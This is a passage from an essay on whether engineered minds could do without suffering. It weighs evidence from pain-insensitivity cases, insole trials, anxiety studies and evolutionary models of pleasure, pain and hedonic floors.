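Brand's team spent years developing an artificial warning system, and Branwen summarises its failure from Brand and Yancey's *The gift nobody wants* (1993). Computerised gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger in real time. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the system off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards.

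Patients could turn the shocks off when they most needed them, which nobody can do with ordinary pain. The problem wasn't simply that the signal was neutral, since the shocks were presumably unpleasant.

People can also know they are injured and still not change their behaviour. Brand once watched a leprosy patient tuck his crutches under his arms and run on a dislocated ankle to get near the front of a line. The man arrived smiling, but stones and twigs had jammed into the end of his leg bone, and Brand had to amputate below the knee.

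A randomised trial with a newer device gives a more hopeful result. Diabetes can damage the nerves in the feet, and people who can't feel pressure may stand or walk on one spot until the skin breaks down into an ulcer. Abbott, Chatwin and colleagues (2019), in *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites*, recruited 90 patients with nerve damage and a recent ulcer from two British clinics. All the patients received insoles that continuously measured the pressure under their feet, but only one group got smartwatch alerts when the pressure was abnormal, with instructions for taking the load off. The researchers followed the patients for up to 18 months, and 58 completed the study.

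| | Alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the final comparison | 32 | 26 |
| Days of follow-up, added over patients | 11,835 | 8,638 |
| New ulcers on the sole | 4 | 10 |
| Ulcers per person per year | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Patients with at least one ulcer | 4 (13%) | 6 (23%) |

The alerts cut the rate of ulcers by 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 91%. The difference in how many patients got an ulcer was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The 71% reduction is based on counting each ulcer separately, even when one person had several, and those ulcers may share a cause. Among the 40 patients who used the system most faithfully, the reduction was 86%, but people who follow instructions may look after their feet better anyway. Vascular News' *Sensory insole system for diabetic patients achieves reduction in recurrent ulcers* reports that Orpyx, which developed the insole,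 helped to fund the trial.

The effect is still plausible, because there is evidence that the alerts changed how patients used their feet. In *An intelligent insole system with personalised digital feedback reduces foot pressures*, Chatwin, Abbott and colleagues (2021) studied 46 high-risk patients over 18 months and found that feedback lowered the pressure under their feet. The patients also seemed to learn from the feedback.

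The insoles may have helped when the gloves and socks didn't partly because responding to them takes so little effort. A patient can often just shift his weight, whereas one of Brand's patients might have had to abandon a job halfway through. The two projects also measured success differently. Brand wanted his patients to stop whenever they were in danger. Abbott and colleagues counted ulcers, and a patient who ignores half of the alerts may still get fewer ulcers. Brand had no control group, so he couldn't rule out that his system prevented some injuries even though patients kept defeating it.

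However, the patients in the insole trial still had bad feelings. All of them had recently had an ulcer, and they may have feared another. A neutral alert can feel urgent because the wearer fears what will happen if they ignore it. The trial suggests that people who already care about their feet can use painless alerts. It doesn't show that someone who had never felt fear, and had no other feeling that made them care, would act on the same alerts.

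Tanya's nerves did send her a signal, a kind of tingling, when she burned herself or bit her finger. But she rather enjoyed it, especially because of the reactions it got from other people.

### Signals that their owner can't switch off

Branwen explains these failures with an idea from machine learning. A complicated agent often needs two levels of learning: a fast, detailed inner level that can optimize for the wrong thing, and a slow outer level that tests what matters. For example, DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. Each agent learned quickly from points it earned during a match. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced agents that did badly with altered copies of agents that did well, so an agent that earned many points while its team lost would eventually be replaced.

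A human planner can make the same kind of mistake, and can't learn from it if it is fatal. Branwen suggests that the painfulness of pain corrects the planner earlier. Pain makes people consider the condition of their skin, muscles and joints when they plan, whatever they believe about the value of what they are doing. They can decide that something else matters more, as they do when they accept a vaccination or, in extreme cases, saw off a trapped hand, but they can't simply dismiss pain like a message on a screen.

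He applies this to an imagined mind, borrowed from the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, that enjoys running across burning sand because the run will get it to water. The sand might be hotter than the mind expected, or there might be no water. If the mind enjoys whatever its plan recommends, it has no signal that the plan is wrong and could happily run until it was crippled.

This is a good objection to letting plans determine feelings, but a much weaker one to gradients of bliss, in which damage could reduce pleasure regardless of the plan. If one of our descendants ran across the sand, her pleasure would drop from +95 to +75 as her burns got worse, even if she was convinced she was doing the right thing. As long as she couldn't edit the drop away, it would still lead her to correct her plan.

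Suppose someone gains 5 points by finishing a job with a hot pan but will later lose 20 from the burn. He is impatient and gives future losses a fifth of their real weight, so the burn counts as 4 and he finishes the job. Now add a signal that takes away 3 points immediately. His losses from finishing now count as 7, so he stops. But if he can turn off the signal by giving up 0.5, they count as only 4.5, so he turns it off and burns his hand. He would make the same choices whether the 3 points were pain or lost pleasure. To stop him, the signal has to be immediate, large enough and hard to switch off.

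Pain is an imperfect guide to damage. Chronic pain can last for years without protecting anyone, and Branwen points out that lying still for too long can injure people who notice nothing wrong. A replacement would only need to be at least as reliable as pain and as hard to evade.

Branwen would probably answer that such a replacement would still be pain, because he thinks the motivation itself makes pain feel the way it does. If he is right, a signal could not be compelling without being unpleasant.

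The unpleasantness of pain can be separated from the sensation. Patients who receive morphine once they are already in pain sometimes report that it is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. Some people who have had a lobotomy report the same. Conversely, a German stroke patient could no longer feel heat or pain on one side of his body, but when doctors heated a spot on his arm he grew agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling. Pearce also needs the unpleasantness to be separable from the urge to act, which these cases don't show. When morphine patients stop minding the pain, they may also lose the urge to do something about it.

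The urge to sneeze is a closer example. The philosopher Gary Drescher, whom Branwen quotes, observes that it is very hard to suppress, yet most people don't find it strongly pleasant or unpleasant. So a signal can make the body act without hurting. But people don't arrange their lives to avoid sneezing, whereas pain leads them to put on gloves before they pick up a hot pan. A replacement for pain would have to influence planning too. Pleasure already does this when people plan an evening around a good meal. I know of no human case in which pleasure serves all the functions of pain, but no case rules it out either.

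### Anxiety, fatigue and performance

Anxiety may also protect people by making them avoid danger before they get hurt. Lee, Wadsworth and Hotopf (2006) tested this in *The protective role of trait anxiety*, using data on 4,070 men and women born in Britain in 1946. Teachers had rated the participants' anxiety at ages 13 and 15. Up to age 25, those rated low in anxiety at 13 died in accidents at 5.9 times the rate of the others. For those rated low at 15, the rate was 1.8 times as high.

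The absolute risks were small. Jarrett (2006) reports in *Don't worry, anxiety has its benefits* that 0.72% of the non-anxious group died in accidents before 25, against 0.1% of the anxious group. Even if all 4,070 participants had faced the higher rate, only about 30 would have died, so a few deaths more or fewer could change the ratio a lot. The study also didn't change anybody's anxiety, so calm teenagers may have had more fatal accidents because they differed from anxious ones in other ways.

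After 25 the advantage reversed, and people with low anxiety as teenagers were less likely to die from causes other than accidents. The ratio was 0.7 for the ratings at both 15 and 16. It was 0 for the ratings at 13 because nobody in the low-anxiety group died from such causes during the follow-up, which again suggests small numbers.

Later research gives more reason to think that high levels of anxiety are harmful. Batty, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological distress, neuroticism, and cause-specific mortality*, call the link between psychological distress and a higher risk of death well established. *Increased mortality among people with anxiety disorders*, a Danish study of people born between 1955 and 2006, reports higher mortality, including deaths from accidents as well as disease, among those with a diagnosed disorder. Perhaps some anxiety protects young people from accidents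 while a severe disorder makes death more likely.

Deaths before 25 affect selection more than deaths in old age because they prevent people from having children. But the effect in the British study would spread anxiety slowly. Suppose that everyone who dies in an accident before 25 is childless, that children inherit their parents' level of anxiety exactly, and that the two groups are otherwise equal. The anxious type would leave about 0.6% more children. It would take about 2,200 generations, or 55,000 years, to grow from one person in a million to half the population. If calm people had even 1% more children for some other reason, the calm type would spread instead.

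Fatigue is milder than pain but affects work more directly. Branwen cites a theory by Robert Kurzban and colleagues that mental effort feels unpleasant because concentrating on one task means neglecting others. On this theory, the discomfort eventually makes people reconsider what they are doing. Amphetamine users, who can concentrate for longer, sometimes find that they have spent the time on something unimportant, such as alphabetising a bookcase.

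Two endurance athletes show how losing this signal can help or harm. Diane Van Deren, an ultramarathon runner, can't keep track of time after brain surgery for epilepsy and never feels tired. She credits this for part of her success. Jure Robič cycled thousands of kilometres while ignoring elaborate hallucinations, and he died cycling. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate why performance in a contest is a poor guide to evolutionary fitness, since a competitor who ignores a warning may win one race and be unable to enter the next.

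### A floor in a safe society and in a competitive one

In a safe, wealthy society, people could probably live with a hedonic floor even if whatever replaced pain worked less well than pain does. Cameron sought help for her joints later than most people would have, but she still got the surgery she needed. Insoles and regular check-ups can catch damage that a person doesn't feel. Such a society could also give children extra protection while they learned what was dangerous. People with the floor would have more accidents, but they could still have as many children as anyone else if others helped pay for the consequences.

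Fierce competition would make the same weaknesses more harmful. If agents could barely earn enough to survive, buying a sensor or spending a week recovering from a burn might determine which of them had descendants. Damage that appears late in a human life would matter more too. A worn hip at 65 hardly affects how many children a person has, but similar wear would put an agent that had to keep working for centuries at a disadvantage.

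Competition would also give agents more reason to ignore warnings. In the hot pan example, a signal worth 3 was enough to stop a man who would gain 5 by finishing. If a rival would take his job unless he finished, the gain might rise to 8, which exceeds the total harm of 7. He would then burn his hand even though he couldn't turn the signal off. If the burns ruined his later work, selection would favour agents with stronger signals. These could be steeper drops in pleasure, but pain would have an advantage if engineers couldn't make such drops urgent enough.

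Even so, competition need not favour as much pain as people feel now. The Marsilis, an Italian family with a different mutation, feel pain from injuries only briefly. Branwen notes that they break bones and collect scars but avoid the worst injuries suffered by people who feel no pain. If a few seconds of pain provide most of the protection, an agent that spends months in agony from an injury it already knows about may be wasting time that a competitor could use.

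## Why did natural selection produce suffering and not just degrees of pleasure?

Animals could in principle have evolved to be motivated by degrees of pleasure alone, since adding the same amount to every reward can leave an agent's choices unchanged. Starving would then feel good, but less good than eating. Whether competition would bring suffering back among future agents depends partly on why starving hurts instead. If it hurts because of some limitation of nerve cells, engineers can build minds without that limitation. But if the cause is a pressure that every competing mind faces, suffering could return even among minds that have no nerve cells.

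### Feelings cost energy

Ng (1995), an economist, asked this question in much the same terms in *Towards Welfare Biology*, starting with why animals feel anything. The human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so consciousness has to bring an advantage big enough to justify the energy it uses. Fixed responses use less energy, but they fail in complicated surroundings, where an animal faces too many situations to inherit a response to each. Oystercatchers, for example, have to learn how to open mussels. Many slow learners die, but birds that master the skill can also use it on other shellfish. Ng suggests that feelings guide such flexible animals, which enjoy what tends to help them survive and breed and suffer from what tends to prevent it.

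This explains only why good outcomes should feel better than bad ones. To explain why some outcomes feel bad, Ng makes three assumptions about costs:

- Enjoyment and suffering both use up energy and tissue.
- Each extra unit of either feeling costs more than the one before.
- Suffering is not much cheaper to produce than enjoyment, and may be dearer.

Suppose, for example, that producing a feeling takes units of resources equal to the square of its intensity, and that an animal needs a gap of 10 between how success and failure feel. If success feels like +10 and failure like 0, one of each takes 100 units. If they feel like +5 and −5, the total falls to 50. If they feel like +85 and +75, two values from Pearce's scale for our descendants, it rises to 12,850. On these assumptions, gradients of bliss would work but would take far more resources than a mixture of pleasure and pain.

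Only the gap matters in this calculation, and Ng shows that this is still true of an animal that weighs its chances. Let $E$ be the enjoyment of success, $S$ the suffering of failure, $P(Y)$ the probability of success after effort $Y$, and $D(Y)$ the unpleasantness of the effort. The animal maximises

$$P(Y)\,E - (1 - P(Y))\,S - D(Y),$$

so it increases its effort until $(E+S)\,P'(Y) = D'(Y)$. The two feelings enter this condition only as a sum. An animal that enjoys success more works harder, and so does one that suffers more from failure.

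### An error in the model

Most animals fail. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a spawning, and in a stable population only about two of all the eggs a female ever lays survive to breed. Ng therefore let $n$ be the number of failures for each success, and asked how a fixed budget would buy the strongest motivation. If $C_E$ is the amount spent on the enjoyment of one success and $C_S$ the amount spent on the suffering of one failure, the problem is to maximise $E(C_E) + S(C_S)$ while keeping $C_E + nC_S$ constant. At the best solution,

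$$n\,E'(C_E) = S'(C_S).$$

If $n$ individuals fail for each one that succeeds, making failure hurt more uses resources $n$ times as often as making success feel better. Selection therefore favors more suffering only while each use adds $n$ times as much feeling as it would if spent on enjoyment. The more often members of a species fail, the less each failure should hurt compared with how good success feels. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. He still concluded that total suffering would exceed total enjoyment because there are so many failures, and he called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

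It does not follow from his assumptions. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, corrected the mistake, which lay in reading the result off a diagram. Suppose that the intensity of either feeling equals its cost raised to a power $a$ between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. The best solution then makes success $n^{a/(1-a)}$ times as intense as failure. With eight failures for each success, the totals can come out either way:

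| Power $a$ | Enjoyment of one success ÷ suffering of one failure | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 512 | 1/64 |

Groff and Ng prove that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment if the square of the function relating cost to feeling also has diminishing returns. They know of no evidence on whether it does, so they recommend agnosticism about whether suffering or enjoyment predominates in nature.

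The Darwinian worry depends mainly on whether the design that uses the fewest resources includes any suffering, and less on which total is larger. With the power functions in the table, that design always includes some, because the first tiny amount of suffering takes almost no resources. Other functions give a different result. Groff and Ng think a logarithmic function is plausible by analogy with perception, since people can tell apart lines of 10 and 11 cm about as easily as lines of 100 and 110 cm.

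Suppose that nine of ten animals fail, and that a feeling that uses $C$ units of resources has intensity $\ln(1 + C)$. If 30 units are available in total, the best plan uses 19 on the one success and about 1.2 on each failure. The intensity of the successful animal's enjoyment is then 3.0, and that of the others' suffering is 0.8 each, or 7.2 together. If only 5 units are available, the best plan uses them all on the success, and the failures feel nothing. A sixth unit would add 0.15 to the successful animal's enjoyment but, if divided among the other nine, only 0.11 to the suffering of each. So on Ng's assumptions, a species with few enough resources for feeling would evolve enjoyment but no suffering, because that would be the most efficient use of them.

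Real animals do seem to suffer when they starve, so either they are not in this position or energy is not the main cost. Groff and Ng leave open what the cost is. It might be the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, the glucose that powers those cells, or the distraction a strong feeling causes. They add that the model would be less informative if feelings evolved mainly to direct attention or regulate mood, rather than to reward and penalise.

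On a computer, a standard 64-bit number takes up 64 bits whether it stands for −5 or +85, so a program that stored its rewards this way would save no space by centring them on zero. A more intense feeling could still take more computation, as it might in an emulation whose software did extra work whenever a simulated nerve cell fired. It might also be more distracting, in any kind of mind. But in either case, constant ecstasy would use as much computation or attention as constant agony, and a mild state in the middle would use the least.

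### The cheapest place for zero

Putting zero in the middle can save resources even without rising costs. Imagine a robot that collects litter and brings home 10, 11 or 13 items a day, each equally often. Its owner motivates it with chocolates, which it likes, and lumps of coal, which it dislikes just as much. Each chocolate or lump costs a dollar. Giving one chocolate per item would cost 34 dollars over three typical days. But only the differences between rewards matter, so the owner could give 0, 1 and 3 chocolates instead, for 4 dollars. The owner could also give one lump of coal for 10 items, nothing for 11 and two chocolates for 13. These signals of −1, 0 and 2 keep the same differences and cost 3 dollars.

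When the cost of a signal is proportional to its size, the cheapest zero is always the median outcome. Moving zero away from the median takes it further from at least half of the outcomes, so the average signal can't get smaller. If the cost is the square of the size, large signals become relatively expensive, and the cheapest zero is the mean. If costs rise so steeply that only the largest signal matters, zero moves to the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes. These rules have different consequences for how the robot feels on average:

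| Cost of a signal | Cheapest zero | Signals for 10, 11 and 13 items | Average signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its size | 11 | −1, 0, +2 | +0.33 |
| The square of its size | 11.33 | −1.33, −0.33, +1.67 | 0 |
| So steep that only the largest matters | 11.5 | −1.5, −0.5, +1.5 | −0.17 |

In the top row, the average feeling equals the mean outcome minus the median. Life is therefore good on average for an agent that has mostly ordinary days and occasional great successes, and bad for one that has occasional disasters instead. For example, if the robot usually did well and brought home 10, 12 or 13 items, its signals would be −2, 0 and +1, which average −0.33. In the middle row, the average feeling is zero whatever the agent's life is like, so a permanent improvement in its surroundings would make it happier only until selection moved the zero point.

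The example also helps estimate how much a hedonic floor would reduce fitness. An owner who refused to use coal would have to set zero at 10 items and spend 4 dollars instead of 3. That is a third more, but the effect on fitness depends on what share of an agent's resources goes to feelings. If feelings used 1% of its resources, the floor would raise its total resource use by about 0.33%. If a rival without the floor could use this saving to leave 0.33% more copies per generation, its descendants would take about 4,150 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. That is over 100,000 years for humans, but only about 11 years for software copied once a day.

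However, if the robot brought home 10 items on more than half its days, the median would be 10, and the most efficient scheme would use no coal. As in the logarithmic version of Ng's model, when the worst outcome is also the normal one, the most efficient option can be to make that outcome feel neutral and reward anything better.

### Nerve cells can't fire at a negative rate

Nerve cells also can't represent negative values directly, because they signal by firing and can't fire fewer than zero times a second. If a single group of cells represented the whole scale of feeling, neutral would have to be somewhere in the middle of its range. Suppose each cell fired 50 times a second in neutral moments, 100 times in very pleasant ones, and not at all in very painful ones. Over ten one-second moments, seven neutral, one very pleasant and two very painful, each cell would fire 450 times.

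Now suppose that there are two groups of cells, one for pleasure and one for pain, and that both are silent when nothing much is happening. A pleasant moment takes 50 firings from a cell in the first group, and a painful one takes 50 from a cell in the second. The same ten moments then take a total of 150 firings from one pair of cells. This is a form of sparse coding, which represents common states with little activity and rare states with more. Separate groups also allow more intense pain. With a single group, pain can't get worse once the cells fall silent, while cells dedicated to pain can keep firing faster, up to a physical maximum.

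There is reasonably good evidence that pleasure and pain depend on partly separate brain systems, even though Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* cites a review that lists sixteen brain regions active in both. Activity in a scan doesn't establish that a region is necessary for a feeling, and damaging or stimulating particular regions can change one feeling without the other. Damage to the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain, can leave people and other animals unable to feel pleasure. Damage to parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, nearer the front, can leave people with pain that no longer bothers them. When experimenters inject a chemical that stimulates this region while a rat is in a particular place, the rat learns to avoid that place even if nothing there hurts it. When the chemical inhibits the region instead, the rat fails to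 avoid a place where something does hurt.

Shriver thinks the two systems also differ in how they connect to motivation. In one experiment he describes, people preferred a solution with a tiny amount of morphine to a saline one, although they reported no extra pleasure from it. In another, amphetamines made rats press a lever frantically for sugar pellets that they didn't seem to like any more than before. Rats with damage to their motivational system still made the facial expressions of pleasure when they got sugar water, but no longer tried to get it. Pleasure and wanting can therefore occur without each other, whereas Shriver argues that suffering always comes with a desire for it to end.

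If Shriver is right, pain is a more dependable motivator than pleasure, at least in brains like ours, and selection could have favoured pain where failing to act is fatal. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to create gradients of bliss just by increasing pleasure in human brains, because some of the resulting people might enjoy their lives without bothering to protect them. It is a smaller problem for someone who can redesign the brain's connections. The link between pleasure and desire varies because of how animal brains happen to have evolved, and an engineer could try to make every drop in pleasure produce a strong desire to reverse it. Shriver concedes that later neuroscience could undermine his claim.

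The firing-rate argument doesn't apply to a mind on an ordinary computer, which can represent good and bad with a single signed number. It might apply to chips that imitate nerve cells and use energy mainly when those cells fire. Even then, it would only be a reason to keep firing low in ordinary moments and to use separate channels for good and bad news, not a reason for the bad-news channel to hurt.

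### Alarms that go off too often

Unlike the explanations so far, which concern where zero lies, the smoke-detector principle concerns how often an animal ends up below it. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but one that misses a fire can get people killed, so a sensible manufacturer accepts many false alarms.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a predator does as much harm as losing 200 units. The animal should run if the probability of a predator is above 1 in 200. If the probability is 1 in 100, an animal that runs from 100 rustles uses 100 units and, on average, avoids one loss of 200. Running is the right choice every time, even though there is no predator in about 99 of the 100 cases. If fear makes the animal run, it feels fear in those cases too.

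This calculation doesn't include the animal's distress. Selection would reduce false alarms if they wasted energy or made the animal ill, but not just because they were unpleasant. This may be why fear and anxiety often seem excessive to the people who have them.

The principle also favours speed. Shriver describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures of pleasant or unpleasant surroundings and then identified the emotions in photographs of faces. When the delay between the two was 200 milliseconds, unpleasant pictures helped people recognise angry faces faster, while pleasant pictures had no similar effect. When the delay was a full second, both kinds of picture had an effect. The researchers suggested that a fast, automatic reaction to bad surroundings helps survival.

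Unlike a limit on firing rates, this constraint also applies to engineered minds. Any agent that has imperfect information and can suffer large losses should act on many alarms that turn out to be false. Better sensors would reduce the number of false alarms, and so would an easy way to check, such as a camera pointed at the grass. But nothing in the principle requires the alarm to be painful. One of the descendants Pearce imagines could drop from +90 to +75 at every rustle and run just as often. If engineers couldn't make such drops urgent enough and had to use real fear, however, the agents would feel it often, because they would still need to act on many false alarms.

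### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Even people who avoid both danger and failure often become dissatisfied. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2007), Rayo and Becker explain this by treating happiness as a tool for comparing options.

They imagine a hunter-gatherer who is looking for fruit. Her genes can't contain information about where the trees and dangers are, but she can see them, so she has to choose where to go herself. She chooses based on how happy she expects the harvest to make her. Her happiness has a maximum and a minimum because her brain is finite, and she can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

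Suppose a forager is choosing between two trees, one yielding an average of 50 fruits a day and the other 48. Each tree's daily harvest varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. Her happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she notices differences of at least 0.01. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 fruits, her average happiness at the two trees would differ by only 0.002, and she couldn't tell which was better. If her happiness were instead 0 for any harvest below 49 and 1 for any harvest above it, she would be happy on 54% of days at the better tree and 46% at the worse one. Her average happiness would then differ by 0.08, which she would easily notice.

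Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best possible arrangement in the basic version of their model. But the jump has to be in the right place. If better rains raise the trees' yields to 500 and 498 fruits, a jump at 49 leaves her equally happy with either tree, so the jump has to move to 499. Rayo and Becker compare this to the pupil, which adjusts to the light so that the eye can still distinguish bright from dark.

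They conclude that selection favours a reference point that follows what a person can expect to achieve. Her own past harvests and her neighbours' harvests are both evidence of this, so she gets used to her own success and is less happy when her neighbours do well. If their harvests rise permanently, the effect on her fades as she gets used to their success. Her happiness goes up and down but keeps returning to its long-term average.

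This is a good explanation of the hedonic treadmill, but it doesn't explain suffering. Rayo and Becker set the limits of happiness at 0 and 1 for convenience, and their result holds for any finite limits. The minimum could be +70 and the maximum +100. The hunter-gatherer would then feel very good even after a poor harvest, and she would still choose the right tree. The model produces suffering only if one adds the theory that falling short of one's expectations feels bad in itself.

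The model implies that engineers should be careful about how they set a minimum level of feeling. Suppose they removed everything below zero from a scale of −10 to +10 without raising the top. Fitting the same outcomes into half the range would halve every difference between them, and people could no longer distinguish some options that they could barely tell apart before. Pearce's proposal avoids this because it also raises the top of the scale. But Rayo and Becker suggest that a wider range of feeling would require more brain resources, and a wide range far above zero may require an especially large amount if Ng is right about the resources that feelings use.

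Limited precision is a much weaker constraint on a computer. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, more than enough to tell 0.050 from 0.048. A digital fruit-picker could therefore use the even scale and choose between trees without having to get used to anything. It could still have a reference point, but for some reason other than the small range of a nerve cell.

### Do animals learn faster from punishment?

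Perhaps suffering persisted because animals learn faster from it than from pleasure. From 1912 onwards, experimenters gave rats a choice between two options and found that rats that were only punished for wrong choices learned faster than rats that were only rewarded for right ones. Psychologists later gave people simple tasks sorting things into two categories, and found that being told when they were wrong helped them more than being told when they were right.

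The number of options may explain much of this. Suppose a learner is testing a rule for sorting things into two categories, and a false rule is no better than random guessing. If she is told "wrong", she knows that the rule is false, and because there are only two categories, she also knows the correct answer. If she is told "right", the rule may be true, or she may have been lucky. If she was 50% confident in the rule before, she should now be 67% confident.

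With four categories, "wrong" still refutes the rule, but it leaves three possible answers. "Right" is more informative now, because a false rule gives the right answer by luck only a quarter of the time, so hearing it should raise her confidence to 80%. Buss and Buss ran a task with four categories in 1956 and found no difference between the two kinds of feedback.

The advantage also seems to depend on brain chemistry. In 2004, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly reported that patients with Parkinson's disease who were taking drugs to replace dopamine learned better from positive feedback than from negative feedback. So even humans don't always learn better from punishment.

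In the human experiments, the benefit comes from information, which people can get from the word "wrong" without much discomfort. The rats' punishments were presumably unpleasant, but the human experiments suggest that some of their effect may also have come from the information they conveyed. An engineered mind needs to learn from its mistakes as much as an animal does, and most real decisions involve more than two options. It could get the same information from a smaller reward if it already had the right expectations.

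Using both signals may still have an advantage. Bees that get rewards for correct choices learn more quickly if they also get punishments for wrong ones. But these bees also get more feedback than bees that only get rewards, and that alone may explain why they learn faster. A fairer test would compare them with bees that get a large reward for a correct choice and a small one for a wrong choice.

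### Does pain have to be stronger than pleasure?

The worst pains seem more intense than the best pleasures. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, suggests that this reflects how much different events affected our ancestors' reproduction. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all the offspring it might still have had, whereas a single act of sex produces a few at most, so it would make sense for the pain of the injury to exceed the pleasure of the sex. Groff and Ng argue that even if suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce, animals should be more averse to losing food than they are keen to gain the same amount, because a loss more often means starvation.

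Shulman argues that minds that don't exist to reproduce could feel much more intense pleasure. He imagines computing hardware whose only purpose is to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware that does the same for pain. He expects the two to be equally efficient, because pleasure and pain would require similar memory, decision-making and conscious reflection.

In the comments under the post, Gwern Branwen objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a few nerves easily causes horrific pain, while intense pleasure is hard to cause. The reply was that evolution explains this too. Damage happens at a particular place in the body, where a nerve can detect it, so it is useful for such nerves to connect directly to pain. What is good for an animal is harder to identify, so the connections to pleasure are less direct. Artificial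 minds wouldn't need to copy either arrangement.

Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, doubts that the claim of equal efficiency has a clear meaning. He imagines comparing fear and pride by counting "fearons" and "pridons" per joule. We can't make that comparison without knowing what one unit of each is. One possible unit is the smallest difference in feeling that somebody can notice, but it is unclear what that would be for an unknown kind of hardware. Hardware that produced a huge number of barely noticeable differences might not seem to be suffering very badly.

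Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. Hardware that produced the most total pleasure might do so by creating a huge number of mild pleasures. So even if pain and pleasure were equally efficient, the worst pain could be far more intense than the best pleasure. Hardware for pain might also be easier to build than hardware for pleasure. These are good objections to treating equal efficiency as established, but they don't refute the simpler suggestion that selection made pain so intense in animals because injuries mattered so much to reproduction.

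That suggestion doesn't justify optimism about minds that compete, because Shulman's symmetry applies to hardware that does nothing but feel. A commenter called Hedonic Treader pointed out under the post that ordinary selection would work against such hardware in an open competition, because the hardware would use resources for feeling instead of reproduction. The agents that spread would still have to avoid dangers and pursue opportunities. If they had feelings, their intensity could again depend on what was at stake.

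The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the imbalance may not disappear, because overwhelming suffering seems to have been adaptive in the past and could be adaptive again wherever similar competition takes place, even among agents with advanced technology. It adds that beings designed for maximum motivation might suffer as intensely as possible. The past is only limited evidence that suffering would be adaptive again, because mutation may never have produced gradients of bliss as an alternative to pain.

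The stakes could also change. The Center considers the objection that, for humans, winning big may matter more than losing big, since a very powerful person can have an enormous number of children. It answers that one death still loses more than one success gains, because death rules out every later success. This answer fails for an agent with backups. If its operator saves a copy every night, an accident destroys at most a day's work, while one valuable contract might pay for a thousand new copies. Such an agent's strongest feelings could be about opportunities instead of injuries, but the size of the stakes doesn't determine whether it would feel intense pleasure at winning a contract or intense distress at missing one.

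## Would a population engineered never to suffer stay that way?

If Pearce's programme succeeded, everybody would have a hedonic floor from birth. People would still differ and have children, so the floor would last only if people with it reproduced at least as successfully as people without it. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price gave biologists a way to analyse such questions by applying game theory to animal fights. They used the term "evolutionarily stable strategy" for a strategy that can resist both mutants and migrants, as Frozen Evolution's *Evolutionarily stable strategy* explains.

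Let $E(A,B)$ be the fitness of a person of type $A$ who deals with people of type $B$. Type $F$, with the floor, is stable against type $N$, without it, if

$$E(F,F) > E(N,F),$$

or if these two are equal and $E(F,N) > E(N,N)$. The second case covers a tie, in which type $N$ does as well as type $F$ while it is rare but does worse once its members start to meet one another.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 lacks the floor, and that such people leave 1% more children than everybody else. The odds that a random person lacks the floor start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of 1.01 in each generation. They become even after $t$ generations, where

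$$t = \frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.01} \approx 694.$$

At 28 years per generation, that is roughly 19,000 years. For software that somebody copies once a day, it is under two years.

If people without the floor have no advantage, selection doesn't spread them. They could still take over by luck, with a probability equal to their present share, 1 in 1,000. A variant that has an advantage can also die out by chance. A single mutant expected to have 1% more children than other people has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line, because most new lines die out while small.

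An advantage can also shrink as a variant spreads. Suppose that people without the floor fight harder because losing hurts, while people with it share with each other and give way to anyone who attacks. Each dispute is over something worth 4 units of fitness, and the loser of a fight is injured and loses 10. The average results for each type are:

| | Against someone with the floor | Against someone without it |
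|---|---|---|
| Person with the floor | 2 | 0 |
| Person without it | 4 | −3 |

A rare fighter gets 4 where other people get 2, so fighters spread. As they become more common, they meet each other more often. Once they make up 40% of the population, both types average 1.2, so fighters stop spreading. The floor isn't stable in this example, but 60% of people still keep it.

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that, in a species capable of both ritual and dangerous fighting, the stable strategy is to fight by ritual but escalate if the opponent does. If people with the floor did this, a rare attacker would get −3 from each dispute while everybody else got 2, so attackers would not spread. A blissful population could therefore defend itself, but only if some pleasant state made people fight back as reliably as anger does.

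### Why constant bliss would not last

Pearce thinks a population with the same maximum pleasure at every moment would be out-reproduced. Constant bliss, like constant depression, would remove the differences between rewards, whereas adding 80 to every reward would preserve them. If feeding a baby and ignoring it both feel like +100, the feeling gives a parent no reason to feed the baby.

The rats that made wireheading famous were highly motivated, but by something that did nothing for their survival. Pearce's essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* describes the experiments, which James Olds and his colleagues began in the 1950s. A rat with an electrode in the right part of its brain would press a lever up to 10,000 times an hour, continue for a day and a night without rest, and cross a powerfully electrified grid to reach the lever. Cocaine can have a similar effect. Rats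 and monkeys with an unlimited supply do almost nothing but take it, and die within a month, whereas those with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep.

Either problem would reduce the number of descendants. Suppose half of a population has an inherited inclination to wirehead, and these people have half as many children as everyone else. After ten generations, only about 0.1% of people would have the inclination.

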